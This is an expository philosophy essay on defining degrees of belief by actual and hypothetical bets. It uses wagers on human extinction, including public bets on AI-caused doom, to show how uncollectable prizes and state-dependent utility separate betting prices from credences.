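# Defining credence by hypothetical bets: the conditional fallacy and the case of AI extinction

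## Defining degrees of belief by actual and hypothetical bets

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain it will rain tomorrow has credence 1 in rain, someone who is certain it won't has credence 0, and most people are somewhere in between. Philosophers, economists and statisticians often work with credences, usually assuming that a reasonable person's credences obey the rules of probability. It is much less clear what a credence of 0.3 is. Nobody measures it by examining the person's brain, and a person who says "thirty per cent" may be guessing at their own credence, as others would be.

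On the classic betting interpretation, a person's credence in a proposition is the rate at which they would bet on it. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy came to the idea independently in the 1920s. It works tolerably well for horse races and rain, but human extinction is harder. Many people have some credence in extinction, whether from an asteroid, a pandemic or artificial intelligence, but nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on it. To keep the interpretation in this case, its defenders have to appeal to the bets a person would accept if payment were possible, and that supposition may change the belief it is meant to define.

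### Price, stake and betting rate

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a certain candidate wins next month's election, and nothing otherwise. The 100 is the stake, and the ticket's cost is the price. Anna is willing to buy the ticket for 30 or to sell it for 30, where selling means taking 30 now and owing the buyer 100 if the candidate wins. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call a bet fair for a person who is willing to take either side of it. The betting rate is the price divided by the stake, here 0.3, provided the ratio is the same for every bet on the proposition that the person finds fair. If Anna meets this condition, so that she also finds 15 a fair price for a stake of 50, for example, the betting interpretation puts her credence in the candidate's victory at 0.3.

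Suppose Anna's credence that the candidate will win is p. If she buys at 30, she gains 70 if the candidate wins and loses 30 otherwise. Her expected gain, the average of the two results weighted by her credences, is therefore 70p − 30(1 − p) = 100p − 30. If she sells at 30, her expected gain is 30 − 100p. She should want only to buy if p is above 0.3, and only to sell if it is below. So if she cares only about expected money and will take either side at 30, p must be 0.3.

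In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares the procedure to weighing. A person prefers to buy the bet at low prices and to sell it at high prices. The price at which they are indifferent between buying and selling is like the point where a balance comes to rest. The stake serves as the unit, as the standard kilogram does for mass.

Willingness to take both sides matters because a buyer has reason to name a low price and a seller has reason to name a high one. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes a psychologist who removes both incentives by having her subject choose the betting rate before she decides whether he will bet for or against the event. Gillies compares the subject to a share dealer who is asked what a share is worth. The dealer will understate its value to someone who wants to sell and overstate it to someone who wants to buy. If he can't tell which the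 customer wants to do, his safest course is to give his real opinion.

### De Finetti's definition

De Finetti's best-known statement dates from 1937. He imagined an individual "obliged to evaluate the rate p" at which he would exchange a sum S, which he gets only if an event E occurs, for the sum pS, which he gets in any case. By definition, p is the probability he attributes to E. If S is positive, he is in effect selling a bet on E, and if S is negative, he is buying one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the philosopher Alan Hájek condenses this to a biconditional: you believe E to degree p if and only if p is your price, in units of utility, for either side of a bet that is worth 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and Hájek uses it instead of money because an extra dollar means more to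 a pauper than to a billionaire. The definition presupposes that each person has exactly one such price for each event, but Hájek grants that some people may have no price, or a range of them.

De Finetti wanted a definition of this kind because he distrusted concepts that came without a test. He followed Einstein, who had explained the simultaneity of distant events by describing how an observer could establish it, and he thought probability needed to be defined in the same way. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes him asking for a definition by reference to experiments that are "at least conceptually feasible". These experiments concern the behaviour of an individual, "real or hypothetical", who faces uncertainty.

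Ramsey reached a similar view by a different argument. He rejected the idea that a credence is the strength of a feeling of conviction that its owner can notice, because people have almost no feelings about the things they take for granted. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread, firmly believing that it will nourish and not poison, without feeling any conviction. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which its owner is prepared to act on it, which a bet can express as a number.

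Berkovitz argues that the usual reading of de Finetti is wrong, and that by an "operational definition" de Finetti meant only a way of measuring credences that people already have. Berkovitz may well be right, but philosophers have discussed the definition under de Finetti's name for decades, and it needs to be assessed regardless of who held it.

### Why actual bets are too few

Rabinowicz and Eriksson distinguish two versions of the betting interpretation. On the actualist version, the bets a person actually makes determine their credences. On the dispositionalist version, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson find more plausible, the person's dispositions to bet determine them. The actualist version is more purely operationalist, since it appeals only to publicly observable events, but it cannot work as a general definition.

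The problem with defining credence by actual bets is that people seldom bet. Anna has never bet on whether her morning train will be late or whether her sister will move abroad, but she has views about both. If only actual bets counted, she would have no credence about the train until she bet on it.

Ramsey's partial reply was that we are, in a sense, betting all our lives. When we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run, and we would stay at home if we didn't believe this strongly enough. This adds a great many actual bets, but most of them measure credence very coarsely. Anna's walk to the station shows that her credence that a train will run is high enough to make the walk worthwhile, but not whether it is 0.9 or 0.97, because she would have gone either way.

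Compound propositions make the shortage much worse. Five logically independent propositions, each of which can be true or false whatever the others are, allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of truth and falsehood. Every compound built from the five with "and", "or" and "not" is equivalent to a selection from those 32 combinations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, non-equivalent compounds. A life of eighty years has about 2.5 billion seconds, so someone who bet on a different one of these compounds every second from birth would cover little more than half of them.

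A defender could try to fill the gaps by calculation. If Anna's credences obey the rules of probability, bets on 31 of the 32 combinations are enough to work out the rest. But people often break those rules, as Hájek notes from the psychological literature, and the betting interpretation was supposed to help explain what is wrong with breaking them. It does so through the Dutch book argument, where a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In Schwarz's example, A and B cannot both be true, and an agent has credence 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and only 0.5 in "A or B". She will pay 0.40 and 0.20 for bets that pay 1 if A is true and 1 if B is true, and will sell a bet that pays 1 if "A or B" is true for 0.50. Whatever happens, she collects as much on the first two bets as she owes on the third, so she loses 0.10. The argument works only if she has her own price for "A or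 B". If that price were calculated from the rules of probability, it would be 0.60, and there would be no mistake to expose.

Rudolf Carnap met the same kind of gap with solubility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts, he proposed a rule for applying the word: if a thing is put in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule works for anything put in water, but it doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Philosophers eventually turned to what the lump would do if it were put in water. Defenders of the betting interpretation have likewise turned to hypothetical bets, an approach already suggested by de Finetti's description of an individual who "would be ready" to exchange one sum for another.

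### The hypothetical-bet analysis

The resulting view is the hypothetical-bet analysis:

> A person's credence in A is x if and only if, were the person in circumstances K and offered a bet that pays 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false, the person would buy the bet at any price below x and sell it at any price above x.

The left side concerns the person now, while the right side concerns circumstances that may never arise. K stands for whatever a defender specifies about those circumstances, such as who makes the offer, what the prize is, how the winner gets it, and whether the person may decline. De Finetti's "obliged" is one such specification, and Gillies's psychologist adds two more by hiding the direction of the bet and keeping the stakes small relative to her subject's wealth. The analysis has no definite content until someone specifies K, and most arguments about the analysis are about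 how to do so.

The right side is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen if something were the case, usually something that isn't. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the account that is most popular among philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). On this account, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because the worlds most like ours in which I strike it contain oxygen and a dry match. "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false because the match has no oxygen in the closest worlds where that antecedent holds. So an extra condition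 in the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one, and a detail added to K can change the price at which Anna would bet. Whether a counterfactual is true also depends on which facts we hold fixed, which can vary with context. W. V. Quine's example was Caesar in command during the Korean War. Caesar would have used the atom bomb if we hold his ruthlessness fixed and update his arsenal, but catapults if we hold his arsenal fixed. Hypothetical bets also require a decision about which facts about the bettor to hold fixed.

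We can describe what a person would do in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, its manifestation, to a certain trigger, its stimulus. A glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if it sits in a cupboard where nothing ever strikes it. According to the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in that way if the stimulus occurred. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and Quine all endorsed this analysis, though counterexamples have since led many philosophers to amend or abandon it. The hypothetical-bet analysis has the same form, with the offer as the stimulus and the purchase or sale as the manifestation. The comparison is attractive because it explains how Anna can have a credence about her train while nobody is offering her a bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that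 a dispositionalist can treat beliefs as the underlying states that determine a person's dispositions to bet, rather than as the dispositions themselves.

### How far the supposition may go

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to "going hypothetical" in this way. They argue that the more remote the supposed circumstances are from the actual ones, the less clear it is that a bet made in them has anything to do with the actual person.

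A man who thinks gambling is a sin can have opinions about an election and still refuse to buy or sell a bet on it at any price. To obtain a betting rate for him, a defender has to write into K either that he has lost the scruple or that someone forces him to bet. Without the scruple he may differ in other ways too, since it is probably part of his religion, which may also affect what he expects of a candidate. If he is forced to bet, Hájek notes, his bets may not reveal his genuine opinion. In either case, the defender still has to show that the hypothetical betting rate expresses the man's actual credence.

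Many suppositions are informative even though they are remote from actual circumstances, so remoteness alone is not an objection to hypothetical bets. A museum vase may be so well guarded that nobody could strike it unless much else were different, but it would still break if struck, because it would be made of the same brittle material. Likewise, a remote supposition about a bettor is harmless if it doesn't change whatever in the person makes the belief as strong as it is. It is hard to tell whether a supposition meets this condition. A chemist can examine the vase without hitting it, whereas no machine exists that can measure degrees of belief directly. Ramsey once speculated about such a machine, a "psychogalvanometer", which would make the bets largely unnecessary.

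Rabinowicz and Eriksson make a related complaint about circularity. They allow that an ingenious philosopher might well construct hypothetical betting rates that match a person's actual credences. For instance, to stop bets about a person's own future actions from influencing those actions, one can suppose that the person expects to forget each bet after making it. But the philosopher relies on "our independent understanding of these degrees of belief" to guide the construction, so the bets do little to explain what the credences are. As an extreme case, let K be whatever circumstances would make the person bet at a rate equal to his or her credence. The biconditional must then be true wherever there are such circumstances, but it is useless as a definition, because nobody could apply it without already knowing what a credence is. A defender therefore has to describe K without mentioning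 the credence, and has to justify the description by something other than the fact that it produces the right number.

### The bet that nobody can collect

In the summer of 1999, when a prophecy of Nostradamus was due to come true, the British bookmaker William Hill was taking bets on the end of the world. *Place Your Doomsday Bets* (Rivers, 1999) reported that customers could choose their own odds, and that the firm's Graham Sharpe was "pretty confident that we won't have to pay out if they're correct". One Londoner, Matthew Dumbrell, had a bet at a million to one and planned to collect his winnings in heaven, where he expected to find bookmakers. Most of the customers wanted a betting slip to frame.

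Bettors without Dumbrell's expectations have to agree with Sharpe. A bet is uncollectable when the event that wins it also prevents the winner from being paid or from using the payment. Suppose that Anna's credence in human extinction within her lifetime is 0.1. As with the election ticket, 10 should be a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if extinction happens. But she will not pay even 1 for it, because if she wins, she and everyone who could pay her will be dead. She would gladly sell such tickets for a penny each. With ordinary circumstances in place of K, the hypothetical-bet analysis therefore assigns her a credence of 0. Hájek makes the general point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that the price of a bet on E may measure a person's credence that E will happen and the prize will be paid, which can be far lower than the credence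 in E.

De Finetti could set this problem aside, because he assigned probabilities only to events that someone can verify, and nobody would be left to verify extinction. But he left "verification" vague, and Berkovitz reads him as allowing highly theoretical and idealised kinds. In any case, Anna has an opinion about extinction and may act on it, so a definition of credence should cover that opinion.

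The remaining option is to include the payment in K and ask which bets Anna would accept if the winner could collect. If K requires a human being to collect after the last human being has died, no possible world satisfies it, and on Lewis's account a counterfactual whose antecedent holds in no possible world is true whatever its consequent. It would then be true that Anna would buy at any price below 10 and sell at any price above it, and equally true with 90 in place of 10, so her credence would be both 0.1 and 0.9. K therefore has to describe something possible, such as a payer who outlives humanity or a prize that arrives before extinction. But Anna would then be betting in a world where someone survives extinction to settle the bet, or where the winnings come early enough to spend, and it is unclear whether her price there would express her actual credence.

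## Why ordinary bets on extinction misstate the bettor's belief

Anna refuses to pay for an extinction ticket. Under de Finetti's rules for betting, anyone who wants to avoid a sure loss has to price the ticket at zero, however likely they think extinction is.

### Fixing the conditions in advance

The parties to a bet need an agreed way of telling who has won. De Finetti built this requirement into his notion of an event. In his late lectures, he said the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event must be "fixed in advance". Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, take this to mean that neither party knows the answer when they bet, and both know they will eventually learn it. Whether something is an event therefore depends on who is betting. Last night's football result is an event for two people who haven't heard it, but not for someone who watched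 the match.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms of a wager that meets the requirement. "Explosive growth" is too vague to bet on, so the parties bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. Otherwise, a rebound from a deep recession might have counted. The side expecting fast growth, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against it. The first side is in effect paying $60,000 for a ticket that pays $300,000 if it wins, a price of 0.2 per unit of stake, and either side could collect if it won.

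### Facts, events and inaccessible sentences

Flaminio and colleagues turn de Finetti's remark into a formal framework. An information state gives each sentence one of three values: true, false or unknown. An accessibility relation specifies which later states the bettors can reach from their present one. The bettors never forget anything, so a sentence keeps its value once they have learned it. Relative to their present state, a sentence is:

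- a fact if they already know whether it is true;
- an event if they do not know yet but, whichever truth value it has, can reach a state in which they learn that it has that value;
- inaccessible if they cannot reach any state that decides it, either way.

In *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) use the weather in Russell Square, London, to illustrate the difference between an event and an inaccessible proposition. Rain there tomorrow is an event. The proposition that a particular number of raindrops fell there last winter is inaccessible, because nobody counted them and nobody can now.

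Theorem 2 of the earlier paper concerns a bookmaker who has posted coherent prices for some events, meaning prices that nobody can exploit to inflict a sure loss, and who then adds a sentence that is not an event. If the new sentence is a fact, its only coherent price is its truth value, 1 or 0. If it is inaccessible, its only coherent price is 0. For example, if the bookmaker prices the raindrop sentence at 0.5, a ticket on it will never pay out, because nobody will ever establish that the sentence is true. De Finetti lets the gambler choose which side of the bet to take, so the gambler can sell the bookmaker a ticket and keep the 0.5. The same argument works for every price above 0.

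The same argument applies to the negation, so "that number of drops fell" and "that number did not fall" both have a coherent price of 0. Yet one of them must be true, so a ticket on "one or the other" is worth exactly 1. Flaminio and colleagues therefore don't require prices to add up when a sentence is inaccessible. A reasonable person can't have credence 0 in both a sentence and its negation, so at least one of these prices differs from that person's credence.

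The theorem depends on what happens to the money when nobody can settle a bet. In the earlier paper, prices are incoherent if some combination of stakes loses money in every accessible state that decides all the sentences. No accessible state decides an inaccessible sentence, so read literally, the definition makes any set of prices that covers such a sentence incoherent, even if the sentence's price is 0. The 2014 paper fixes this by having the seller of an undecided bet keep the price and pay nothing. If sellers had to refund the price, nobody could lose on such a bet, and any price for it would be coherent.

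An example from quantum mechanics comes closer to extinction. Let p be the sentence that an electron has a certain position, and q that it has a certain energy. Flaminio and colleagues suppose that an agent can learn whether p is true or whether q is true, but not both. Each sentence on its own is an event. An agent who finds either sentence false learns that "p and q" is false, but an agent who finds one true can't check the other, so no agent can find the conjunction true. Anyone who buys a ticket on it will lose the money, so the earlier paper gives it a price of 0. Someone who overlooked the limits on observation might have spread their credence evenly over the four combinations and offered 0.25.

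De Finetti discussed cases of this kind and held that A and B may each be an event although "A and B" is not, because nobody can observe both. Berkovitz (2011), in *The World According to De Finetti*, argues that for de Finetti the rules of coherence depend on what people can verify. Berkovitz points out that if nobody can ever settle a bet, nobody can base a Dutch book on it, and the usual reason for calling some credences incoherent disappears. On this reading, the conjunction has no probability, rather than a probability of 0.

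### The coherent price of extinction

Flaminio and colleagues do not apply their framework to extinction, but the reasoning of the electron example applies here too. Let E be the sentence "humans are extinct by 2040", and suppose Anna bets on it with Ben. If E is false, they or their heirs will find out on the first day of 2040. But nobody can ever discover that E is true, because then nobody will be in any information state.

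A bet on E can be settled only if E is false, because otherwise no one is left to settle it. A ticket that pays 1 if E is true therefore never pays out. If Anna will buy it for more than 0, Ben can sell her as many as she will take and keep the money, so the coherent price is 0. A ticket that pays 1 if E is false pays out whenever the bet is settled. If Anna sells it for less than 1, Ben profits whenever the bet is settled, so the coherent price is 1. These prices are the same for Anna, whose credence in E is 0.1, as for someone whose credence is 0.9 or one in a billion.

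All three would look certain that humanity will survive. Their prices don't reveal the error, because 0 and 1 add up to 1, as the rules of probability require. In the raindrops example, both prices were 0, so they could not be credences.

Survivors could learn that E is false, but nobody could learn that it is true, so E is neither inaccessible in the strict sense nor an event. The same is true of the electron conjunction, which the earlier paper prices by an argument analogous to the theorem, not by the theorem itself. The 2014 paper is stricter and assigns prices only to facts, events and inaccessible sentences, so E has no price. The paper also gives no price to the sentence that a certain computer program will eventually stop. This is the reverse of E, because in the paper's set-up observers can find out that the program has stopped, but never that it will run for ever. In *The epistemic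 structure of de Finetti's betting problem*, Flaminio and Hosni call it irrational to bet on something that may be true but whose truth the players will never ascertain, which almost exactly describes a bet on E. Neither a price of 0 nor the lack of a price reflects Anna's credence of 0.1 in E.

De Finetti's other method of eliciting credences has the same defect. He came to prefer a scoring rule, which needs no opponent and penalizes a forecaster by the squared distance between the forecast and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Someone with credence c who announces x expects a penalty of c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x², which is smallest when x = c, so forecasters do best by announcing their actual credence. Flaminio and colleagues note that nobody could compute the penalty for a forecast on an inaccessible sentence. If E is true, nobody could collect the penalty of (1 − x)². That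 leaves an expected penalty of (1 − c)x², which is smallest at x = 0 for every credence below 1.

De Finetti's restriction to verifiable events would exclude extinction, and Flaminio and colleagues hold that only uncertainty about events is relevant to decisions. But a government's decision to pay for telescopes to spot dangerous asteroids depends on how likely extinction is. The decision is reasonable if extinction is likely enough and the telescopes make it less likely, even though nobody would be left to learn that they had failed.

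### Bets paid in advance

We get a price of 1 for a ticket on survival by counting only what the parties hold at settlement. If the buyer pays today, the seller can spend the money before the world ends. Someone who expects extinction may then be glad to sell the ticket for much less than 1.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan thus bought a ticket on survival with a stake of $200 at a price of $100.

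Caplan and Yudkowsky specified the conditions of the bet. The world has not ended if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". Speculation that humanity lives in a simulation makes no difference if everyone still appears to be there. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies. Living people would have to apply all these terms. Caplan remarked that he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect afterward whatever the cause. For the same reason, anything the bet reveals about Yudkowsky's credence concerns extinction in general, although the terms mention only AI.

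Let p be Yudkowsky's credence that the world will end before 2030. Let r be his real discount rate, the annual rate at which he prefers present to future money for reasons unconnected with extinction. To him, $100 now is worth as much as 100(1 + r)¹³ dollars thirteen years later. He expects to repay 200(1 − p). If he cares only about expected money, he breaks even when

> 100(1 + r)¹³ = 200(1 − p), so that p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

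At a discount rate of 0, the break-even credence is 0.50. At 2%, it falls to about 0.35, because (1.02)¹³ is about 1.29. At 5.5%, it is about 0, because $100 doubles in thirteen years at that rate. Caplan had noticed this, and regarded the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same closing date. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for a repayment of $500, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn had made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who thought extinction extremely unlikely. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice.

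All three bets require the pessimist to repay double, but both of Colbourn's run for a little under four years. Over a shorter term discounting has less effect, so the break-even credence is higher:

| Real discount rate | Break-even credence, 13 years | Break-even credence, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5.5% | about 0 | 0.38 |
| 10% | accepts at any credence | 0.27 |

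### What accepting or refusing reveals

A pessimist who cares only about expected money and accepts the bet shows that his credence is at or above the break-even figure. With a discount rate of 2%, Yudkowsky would have accepted Caplan's terms at a credence of 0.36 or 0.99. Caplan's acceptance likewise sets an upper bound. If his discount rate was also 2%, his credence was at most about 0.35, a bound far higher than the credence one would expect from someone who called the worry "fanciful".

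Even these bounds depend on the bettor's attitude to risk. Suppose the discount rate is 0, but having to repay $200 would be two and a half times as bad for the pessimist as gaining $100 now would be good. The break-even credence is then 0.6. Someone who enjoys a gamble might accept the bet at a credence well below 0.5. Attitude to risk matters little for a $200 debt but could matter a good deal for one of €20,000. The value of money may also differ between a world about to end and one that carries on, which is part of the problem of worthless prizes.

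The chance of default also matters. One reader of Caplan's post thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. If Yudkowsky gave a probability of 0.9 that they would, his break-even credence at a 2% discount rate would drop from 0.35 to 0.28.

People also accept such bets for reasons other than the money. Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that his side of the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was using Caplan's luck to keep the world intact. Colbourn said that he wanted to show he was serious, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028. He also thought there was a roughly even chance of extinction before his debt to Grilo fell due, but his motives would have justified the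 bet at a much lower credence.

Refusals to bet are no easier to interpret. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they would all do so if they took their own view seriously. Someone who borrows $100 for four years at a real interest rate of 10% would owe about $146. If their credence in extinction before the loan falls due is 0.2, they expect to repay about $117. At a discount rate of 2%, having $100 now is worth only about $108 in four years, so the loan is a bad deal. With a credence of 0.9, the expected repayment is about $15, and refusing the loan would be hard to explain on financial grounds. Caplan's complaint therefore has some force against people who say that extinction is nearly certain within a few years, but very little against those who give it a one in five chance.

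The pessimist must also spend the money. If Yudkowsky had put his $100 in an account that paid a real 2%, he would have about $129 in 2030 and owe $200. He would be $71 short if humanity survived, and the account would be no use to him if it didn't. The bet is therefore not worthwhile for someone who saves the money, whatever his credence in extinction.

In principle, a series of offers could replace the bound with an exact figure. If R is the largest repayment a pessimist would agree to make in 2030 in return for $100 in 2017, then the pessimist's credence in extinction by 2030 is p = 1 − 100(1 + r)¹³/R, where r is the annual discount rate. At a discount rate of 2%, a limit of $1,000 would mean a credence of about 0.87. Prepaid bets therefore avoid the price of 0 without an imagined payer, but r can't be worked out from the bets. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's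 post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Suppose that $200 is the limit for each of three people. One has a credence of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0, another has a credence of 0.35 and a discount rate of 2%, and the third is certain of survival but has a discount rate of about 5.5%. All three would accept and refuse the same repayments in 2030. Offering them ordinary loans over the same period would not distinguish them, because extinction would cancel those debts too.

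## Separating belief from the value of the prize

Suppose someone could settle a bet on extinction and pay the winner in full. The argument for a price of 0 would then fail, because it depends on nobody ever being able to establish that the buyer had won. But Anna's price might still differ from her credence, because 100 might be worth much less to her if humanity has died out than if it hasn't. A prize has state-dependent value when its value depends on which state of the world is actual. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s, under the name of state-dependent utility, and most of their examples concern illness and insurance.

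### Betting with forged money

Bradley and Leitgeb's *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* describes a case called Forgery. A bookie flips a fair coin and then offers you a bet that it landed heads. If it landed tails, all the money is real. If it landed heads, someone has swapped your notes and the bookie's for forgeries that neither of you can detect. You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you will either lose real money or win worthless paper. Yet your credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because the offer looks the same either way and you have learned nothing about the coin.

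The example uses forged notes so that the offer gives you no information about how the coin landed. If the bookie instead made no offer after heads, you could infer from an offer that the coin had landed tails. Your credence in heads would then fall to about 0 along with your price, and the two would still match.

In a variant called Hallucination, you get two real bets on heads, one after the other, if the coin landed tails. If it landed heads, you get one real bet and hallucinate another, in an order you can't discover. Bradley and Leitgeb divide the possibilities into four, each with probability 1/4. At even odds, you lose your stake in both tails cases, win the same amount if the coin landed heads and the bet is real, and neither win nor lose if the bet is a hallucination. On average you lose a quarter of the stake. You break even at a betting rate of 1/3, although your credence in heads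 is 1/2.

Bradley and Leitgeb attribute the discrepancy to a correlation, unknown to the bettor at the time, between the size of the bet and its outcome. They can treat both cases as exceptions because they need only a norm that people may bet in line with their credences when other things are equal. Someone who defines credence as a betting rate can't make exceptions, so they must wrongly put your credence in heads at 0 in Forgery and 1/3 in Hallucination.

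A defender might reply that a forged note isn't a payment, so nobody in Forgery has offered you a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. That seems fair, but the reply doesn't help when the money is genuine and only its value to the winner changes.

### How the value of money changes the price

Let p be Anna's credence in an event E, and suppose that extra money is worth k times as much to her if E occurs as it is otherwise. A ticket pays 1 if E occurs and costs c, and the parties settle both price and prize after the outcome. If E occurs, Anna gains 1 − c, which is worth k(1 − c) to her. If E doesn't occur, she loses c. She is indifferent to buying when

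> pk(1 − c) = (1 − p)c, so that c = pk/(pk + 1 − p).

A seller's gains and losses are the same with the signs reversed, so she is indifferent to selling at the same price. With a credence of 0.1, her price depends on k as follows:

| Value of money if E occurs, relative to otherwise (k) | Fair price (c) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 |

Forgery is the case where k = 0. Hallucination works like k = 0.5, because only half the bets you seem to make after heads are real. With k = 0.5, the formula gives 1/3 for a credence of 1/2.

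The number k depends only on the value of extra money, not on how bad E is. Anna may regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still have a k of 1, provided another 100 would do her as much good after it as without it. She would suffer the other harms of extinction whether or not she bets, so they don't affect her price. Her price does depend on when she pays. If she pays for the ticket in advance, with money she would otherwise enjoy spending now, and that money is worth as much to her as money after survival, her price is pk. For a k of 3, that is 0.3 instead of 0.25.

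Someone who knows only Anna's price can't work backwards to her credence. A price of 0.1 fits every credence between 0 and 1, each with its own k:

| Credence (p) | Value of k that makes 0.1 the fair price |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.50 | about 0.11 |
| 0.90 | about 0.012 |

The usual safeguards don't separate Anna's belief from the value of the prize. She will take either side of the bet at 0.1, so hiding which side she'll get reveals nothing more. Her fair price for a ticket on survival is 0.9, so her prices add up to 1 and nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

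Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example where k is above 1. A man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and his wife thinks there is a 10% chance he will recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If it would be worth three times as much, she will bet on his recovery at a rate of 0.25. An observer who took this rate for her credence would think she was much more confident of his recovery than she is.

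### Rival representations of the same choices

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to show that choices do reveal credences. He described an act as a list of what a person would get in each possible state of the world, and proposed postulates for preferences among acts. A person whose preferences obey these postulates can be represented as maximising expected utility, with one utility function for prizes and exactly one set of probabilities for the states.

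The word "exactly" depends on an assumption. Savage's probabilities are unique only if a given prize has the same utility in every state, and his postulates don't guarantee this. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out the difficulty in 1990, and the philosopher Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a compact version of the argument. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(f(s)) the utility of what act f yields in that state. The expected utility of f is the sum of p(s)u(f(s)) over all the states. Now take any other probabilities q(s) that are above 0 wherever p(s) is. Since

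> p(s)u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(f(s)),

we can replace p with q and multiply the utility of every prize in state s by p(s)/q(s). Every act keeps its expected utility, so the two representations predict the same choices. No further offer of a bet can separate them.

Suppose Anna's credence in extinction is 0.1 and her k is 1. A theorist who wants to assign her a credence of 0.5 instead can multiply the utility of money after extinction by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its utility after survival by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. On this account, money is worth a ninth as much after extinction as after survival, which is the k of about 0.11 in the table.

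Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if a certain candidate wins and two dollars if she loses, and that Anna finds a dollar bet on the candidate fair at a rate of 1/2. If she bets in euros at a rate of c, winning brings her 1 − c euros, worth 1 − c dollars, and losing costs her c euros, worth 2c dollars. The fair rate is now 1/3, though her opinion of the candidate's chances hasn't changed. If we assume that dollars have the same value to her whether the candidate wins or loses, her credence is 1/2. If we assume this of euros instead, her credence is 1/3. Her choices fit either assumption, so we can't determine her credence from them alone.

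### Betting on a spouse's survival

The best-known example in this literature comes from the economist Robert Aumann, in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), published in a book by Jacques Drèze. A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The question is whether his bets on the outcome would reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive.

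In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon. His wife wants his expert opinion before she decides on the operation, so she has a decision theorist offer him bets. What the bets reveal depends on how her death would affect him.

In one version, Mr Smith would be downhearted if the operation failed, and would then get half as much value from any sum of money. If he thinks success and failure equally likely, his betting rate for failure is 1/3. His preferences obey all of Savage's postulates, so nothing alerts a theorist who takes 1/3 to be his credence to the error. Mrs Smith comes to believe that her husband is more optimistic than he is, and may consent to the operation on that basis.

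In another version, Mr Smith would be so devastated if the operation failed that no sum of money would matter to him. Savage called an event null for a person who is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what they yield if the event occurs, and his theorem gives every null event a probability of 0. Mr Smith thinks the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, but because he doesn't care what he would win or lose if it fails, the theorem implies that he is certain it will succeed. Baccelli distinguishes cognitively null events, which the person rules out, from conatively null events, which the person considers possible but would not care about winning or losing any prize in. Ordinary choices are the same in both cases. If money would be worthless to Anna after extinction, then extinction is conatively null for her, and Savage's theorem assigns it a probability of 0 even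 if someone could pay her.

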